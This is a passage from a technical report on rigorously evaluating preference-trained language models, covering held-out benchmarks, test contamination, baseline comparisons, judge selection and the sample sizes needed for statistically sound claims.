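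The table shows how DPO changed the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, in points. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. IFEval-OOD does the same with 52 new types of instruction.

| Skill | Development test | Change | Unseen test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.8 | GPQA | −0.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | −2.1 | AGIEval | +5.6 |
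| Mathematics | MATH | +10.5 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.7 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −2.0 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | +8.3 | IFEval-OOD | +6.3 |
| Average | | +3.4 | | +2.0 |

Mathematics scores rose substantially on the development tests but hardly at all on the unseen test, so the development tests alone would have overstated the improvement. The same was true of the 70-billion-parameter model, which gained 9.3 points on MATH but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics over DPO and reinforcement learning together.

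Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, and mainly blame formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it on the other test, which did not ask for it. This disrupted their reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss some answers. The models may therefore have learned more mathematics than their score on the unseen test shows. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, without knowing which model wrote them, would help to separate reasoning errors from scoring errors.

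The paired tests also help identify which data are useful. When the team left out synthetic examples written for particular skills, the fine-tuned model's IFEval score fell by 19.2 points, but its IFEval-OOD score rose by 0.4. Those examples had evidently taught it IFEval's list of instructions. Leaving out the mathematics data lowered the MATH score by 8.0 points and the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0, so what the model learned from that data carried over to the second test.

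The team concludes that its training generalises well to the unseen tests. It also writes that the later stages improved scores on the harder unseen tests in reasoning and coding. That is true of the larger model, but the smaller one's BigCodeBench score fell from 11.5% to 7.4%. The test has only 148 problems, so this is a drop from 17 correct answers to 11.

### Leaked questions, ceilings and floors

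A model's training data can contain test questions even if its developers have never seen the test. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual check, which is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Using runs of eight words, the Tülu 3 team found test questions in several popular open datasets. For example, UltraFeedback overlapped with TruthfulQA, and NuminaMath overlapped with MATH.

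The first overlap could affect the SPPO results described earlier. Wu and colleagues took SPPO's prompts from UltraFeedback, and TruthfulQA supplied 56% of SPPO's average gain on Llama 3. If their copy of UltraFeedback contained the overlapping questions, part of that gain came from training on test questions. Tsai and colleagues searched their own UltraFeedback data for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and found 13, too few to explain their results, but they did not search for near-duplicates.

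Searching the training data for a test problem's wording also misses copies with different numbers. Lambert mentions that reinforcement learning with random rewards improves a model's benchmark scores, which he attributes to pretraining on data very close to the benchmark. He says this has confused much early work on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Comparing scores before and after training removes part of the problem, because a leaked test raises the starting score too. But training could also make a half-memorised answer easier to produce. Newly written questions and generated puzzles like Knights and Knaves are less likely to have leaked. The developers should also repeat the experiment on a model from another family.

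Easy tests also leave little room to measure improvement. Qi and colleagues report that Gemma 3 12B already scores 94.4% on GSM8K, so it misses only about 74 of the 1,319 problems. If training removed a quarter of those errors, the score would rise by only 1.4 points. Some of the missed problems may also have wrong reference answers. The developers should choose tasks on which the starting model scores well below 100% but well above guessing, so that the tests can detect both gains and losses.

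### Which comparison runs are needed?

A higher score on a clean held-out task shows that the trained model is better than the starting model under those test conditions. The next table lists runs that help explain why.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model with a carefully chosen prompt | Training taught a format that a prompt could have supplied |
| Best of $n$ answers from the starting model | Training only replaced a search through several answers |
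| Preference training with random labels | Any training on these answers would have helped |
| One round with the same number of updates | More training helped, and fresh answers did not matter |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | The model learned from the teacher |
| Preference training with correct labels | The prompts had nothing more to teach, whoever labelled the answers |

Developers can easily overlook the effect of the prompt. On DeepMind Mathematics, Lambert and colleagues raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 20.0% to 39.4% by replacing a prompt designed for pretrained models with one suited to chat models. This gain of 19.4 points is about six times the 3.1 points that their own 8-billion-parameter model gained on the test from DPO and reinforcement learning combined. Developers should search for a good prompt on the development tasks, putting equal effort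 into the starting and trained models. They also need to run every baseline themselves because, as Lambert warns, different laboratories often use different prompts and sampling settings to produce their scores.

Best-of-$n$ should use the same scorer as training. In the puzzle experiments, writing and checking the answers took 136 calls to the model per prompt. If the starting model does as well using best-of-$n$ with that scorer as the trained model does with a single answer, training may only have sharpened the model.

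With random preference labels, the DPO loss is lowest, on average, when training leaves the relative odds of the two answers unchanged. If a model trained on these labels still improves, it must be learning from something other than the preferences.

Methods should be compared after equal amounts of training, because settings that seem unrelated can change how much training a model gets. When Tsai and colleagues raised the number of student answers per prompt from one to five, the number of preference pairs rose from 6,733 to 68,524. With one pass over the data, the second run therefore made about ten times as many updates. To test whether repeated rounds help, they propose, but did not run, a comparison between the full method and ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs, with the same starting model, selection rule, range of prompts and number of updates.

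For tasks with checkable answers, a run trained on correct labels for the same number of rounds gives an upper reference for a run trained on the model's own labels. If even correct labels do not improve performance on the held-out tasks, the training prompts were probably unsuitable for testing transfer. A failure to improve with the model's own labels would then be weak evidence about self-judgement.

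### Was the supervised baseline too weak?

The teacher comparison has already overturned one popular conclusion. In early 2024, many open models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on preferences from a stronger model, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The DPO stage usually brought a large improvement. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the two stages used different teachers. GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning answers and GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

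One study compared two ways of training several base models on the same set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. The AI-feedback method used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning and the rest for DPO. The comparison method fine-tuned each model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no preferences.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning answers, AI feedback raised most models' win rates by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage process for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers as well as the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from comparing it with a model fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers.

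The test conditions favoured AI feedback, because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final answers with the same instructions. AI feedback still did not win, which is quite convincing evidence against an advantage for chat models of that period. The experiment did not test transfer to other tasks, and Sharma and colleagues caution against applying the result to human feedback. People may recognise a detailed answer more easily than they write one, so their preferences can add something that the answers they write lack.

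They illustrate a possible cause with a simulated choice between 100 answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improves the student, but it almost never samples an answer as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher works better. They expect the advantage of imitation to shrink or reverse if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher.

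Another of their experiments tested the effect of self-generated data directly. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 7B on preference pairs that combined an answer from the teacher with one from either the model being trained or the other model. Mistral's win rate was 71.1% with its own answers and 68.5% with Llama's, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Llama's was 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The choice of base model mattered far more than which model's answers it trained on. To support a claim that a gain comes from a model's own answers, an evaluation should include the same comparison with another model's answers.

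When the training loop has no teacher model, the matching control is a model fine-tuned only on the answers it rated highest itself. Comparing the two models tests whether the rejected answers contributed anything.

### Choosing and checking the judge

Because of preference leakage, chat answers need a judge that has no connection with the training signal. The judge should come from a different model family than the teacher, the grader and the base model of any reward model. Tsai and colleagues list a judge from outside the GPT family among the most important additions to their experiment.

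The developers should also check the judge against people on each kind of task. For a test of 11 kinds of request, Lambert and colleagues collected four human judgements on each pair of answers and tried several automatic judges. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people most often overall, but for open questions and fact checking, a simple measure of similarity to a human-written answer agreed with people more often than any language model did. The final combination of methods agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while people agreed with each other 67% of the time. However, the judge was not independent of the models under test, because Tülu 3 also builds on Llama 3.1.

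To catch overoptimisation, the developers should plot the proxy reward and the gold measure against KL divergence from the starting model for every saved checkpoint, using prompts from outside the held-out tasks.

### How many questions?

Even with the right comparisons, a small gain may be due to chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues for treating language model evaluations as statistical experiments and reporting how precise their results are.

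The precision of a before-and-after comparison depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 questions. After training, the model gets 110 questions right that it used to get wrong, and 90 wrong that it used to get right. Its accuracy has risen by 2 points, and the two versions disagree on 20% of questions. If $n$ is the number of questions, $q$ the share on which the models disagree and $d$ the difference in accuracy, the standard error is

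$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The gain is only 1.4 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. Treating the two scores as independent would waste information. With accuracies of 60% and 62%, it would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

The number of questions needed to detect a true gain of $d$ is approximately

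$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q-d^2}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a 2-point gain with 20% disagreement, $n$ is about 3,900. The table shows the smallest gain that some common tests could reliably detect under the same assumptions.

| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
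| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 5.6 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 148 | 10.0 |

Qi and colleagues' closed loop raised Gemma 3 4B's MATH500 score by 1.6 points, far less than this threshold. They averaged scores over four answers per question, which reduces sampling noise and so lowers the threshold somewhat. Showing that a model has retained an ability can take even more questions. If the models before and after training disagree on 10% of questions but have the same true accuracy, ruling out a loss of more than 1 point takes about 6,200 questions, using a one-sided 5% test with the same 80% chance of success.

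Win rates have standard errors too, but the one AlpacaEval reports for length-controlled win rates is misleading. In tests by Tsai and colleagues, it was at most 0.26 points, compared with up to 1.9 for raw win rates. It measures only how precisely the regression that adjusts for length fits, so they did not use it to compare models.

### Several tasks at once

The more tasks there are, the more likely it is that one changes by chance. With ten independent tasks and no real change on any of them, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

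$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The chance of at least one false improvement is 22%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tasks. Each task must then pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point gain from 3,900 to about 6,600. Alternatively, the developers can name the average over all tasks as their main result in advance and use results on individual tasks to suggest what to study later.

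An average over ten tasks, however precise, describes only those ten. A claim of improvement on unseen tasks in general must also account for how much the change varies from task to task. After DPO, the smaller Tülu 3 model's five unseen scores changed by −0.7, +5.6, +0.7, −2.0 and +6.3 points. If those tests were a random sample of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would run from about −2.7 to +6.6. Five tasks that vary this much cannot establish a general gain of 2 points, and detecting one reliably would take about 30. Benchmarks are never a random sample, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why six tasks are weak evidence of a general improvement.

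### How many training runs?

All these calculations concern one trained model. Training it again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, and neither adding test questions nor repeating the evaluation would show how different. Lambert reports that when Olmo 3's developers kept the evaluation setup constant, reasoning models' scores on most tests had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points. The error ranges in the puzzle experiments likewise come from sampling answers four times from models that were each trained once.

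The runs by Tsai and colleagues suggest that results could vary much more when training is repeated. Their main Llama run reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.32% against GPT-4o. Another run of the full method, used as a reference for their ablations, reached 43.90%, with answers 41% longer. A third, with the same grading margin but different scripts and a limit on training steps, reached only 37.72%. Because the settings were not identical, the 7.6-point spread may not be due to chance alone. But it is larger than the 6.9-point effect of removing the teacher's answers, which was measured with one run of each version.

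Estimating how much final scores vary between runs requires more than one run of each method. If the standard deviation is 1 point, two methods with three runs each must differ by about 2.3 points in mean score for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs each, the required difference falls to about 1.5 points.

### What can a small laboratory leave out?

Training the comparison models takes most of the resources. One three-round run by Tsai and colleagues on 63,967 prompts took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 128,000 calls to GPT-4o. Half of those calls produced teacher answers that later runs could reuse. Training the main method and three controls three times each would take about 20 days on the same GPUs. Training the main method and its closest rival three times each, and the other two controls once each, would take about 13 days.

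Testing takes much less compute than training. Ten tasks with 3,900 questions each require 39,000 answers, about an eighth of the 320,000 that the student writes during one training run. Even a small laboratory therefore has little reason to leave out held-out tasks, paired comparisons, a search for overlapping questions or a well-prompted starting model.

A laboratory that cannot afford the full evaluation can make a narrower claim. A single training run supports a claim about that checkpoint but not about the method, and results from one model family support a claim only about that family. Without the teacher comparison, the laboratory can say that the whole procedure improved the model, but not that self-generated data did. It needs human raters only if it makes a claim about chat quality, and verified labels only if it makes a claim about how good the model's own judgements are. Using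 a smaller model or fewer prompts would also leave money for repeated runs, which are usually more useful than one larger experiment.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table gives the minimum evidence that would make each claim reasonable. In every row, the comparison is with the model just before preference training, on test questions that were not used to choose settings or checkpoints.

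| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Wins more comparisons | One fixed judge and set of prompts, a standard error, and answer lengths |
| Writes better chat answers | The above, with an unrelated judge and a check against human raters |
| Keeps its other skills | A stated maximum loss that the data rule out, on tasks where the model began well above guessing |
| Solves harder problems | Accuracy at each level of difficulty, plus pass@k if the claim is a new ability |
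| Carries over to a new domain | The change in the new domain, with no prompts or teacher answers from it in training |
| Improves because of self-generated data | Random-label, equal-training and teacher comparisons, over several training runs |
| Improves on unseen tasks | Many untouched tasks with varied answer formats, several training runs and a second model family |

Evidence for a claim in the table does not establish the claims above it. For example, a model can improve in a new domain and still get worse at arithmetic.
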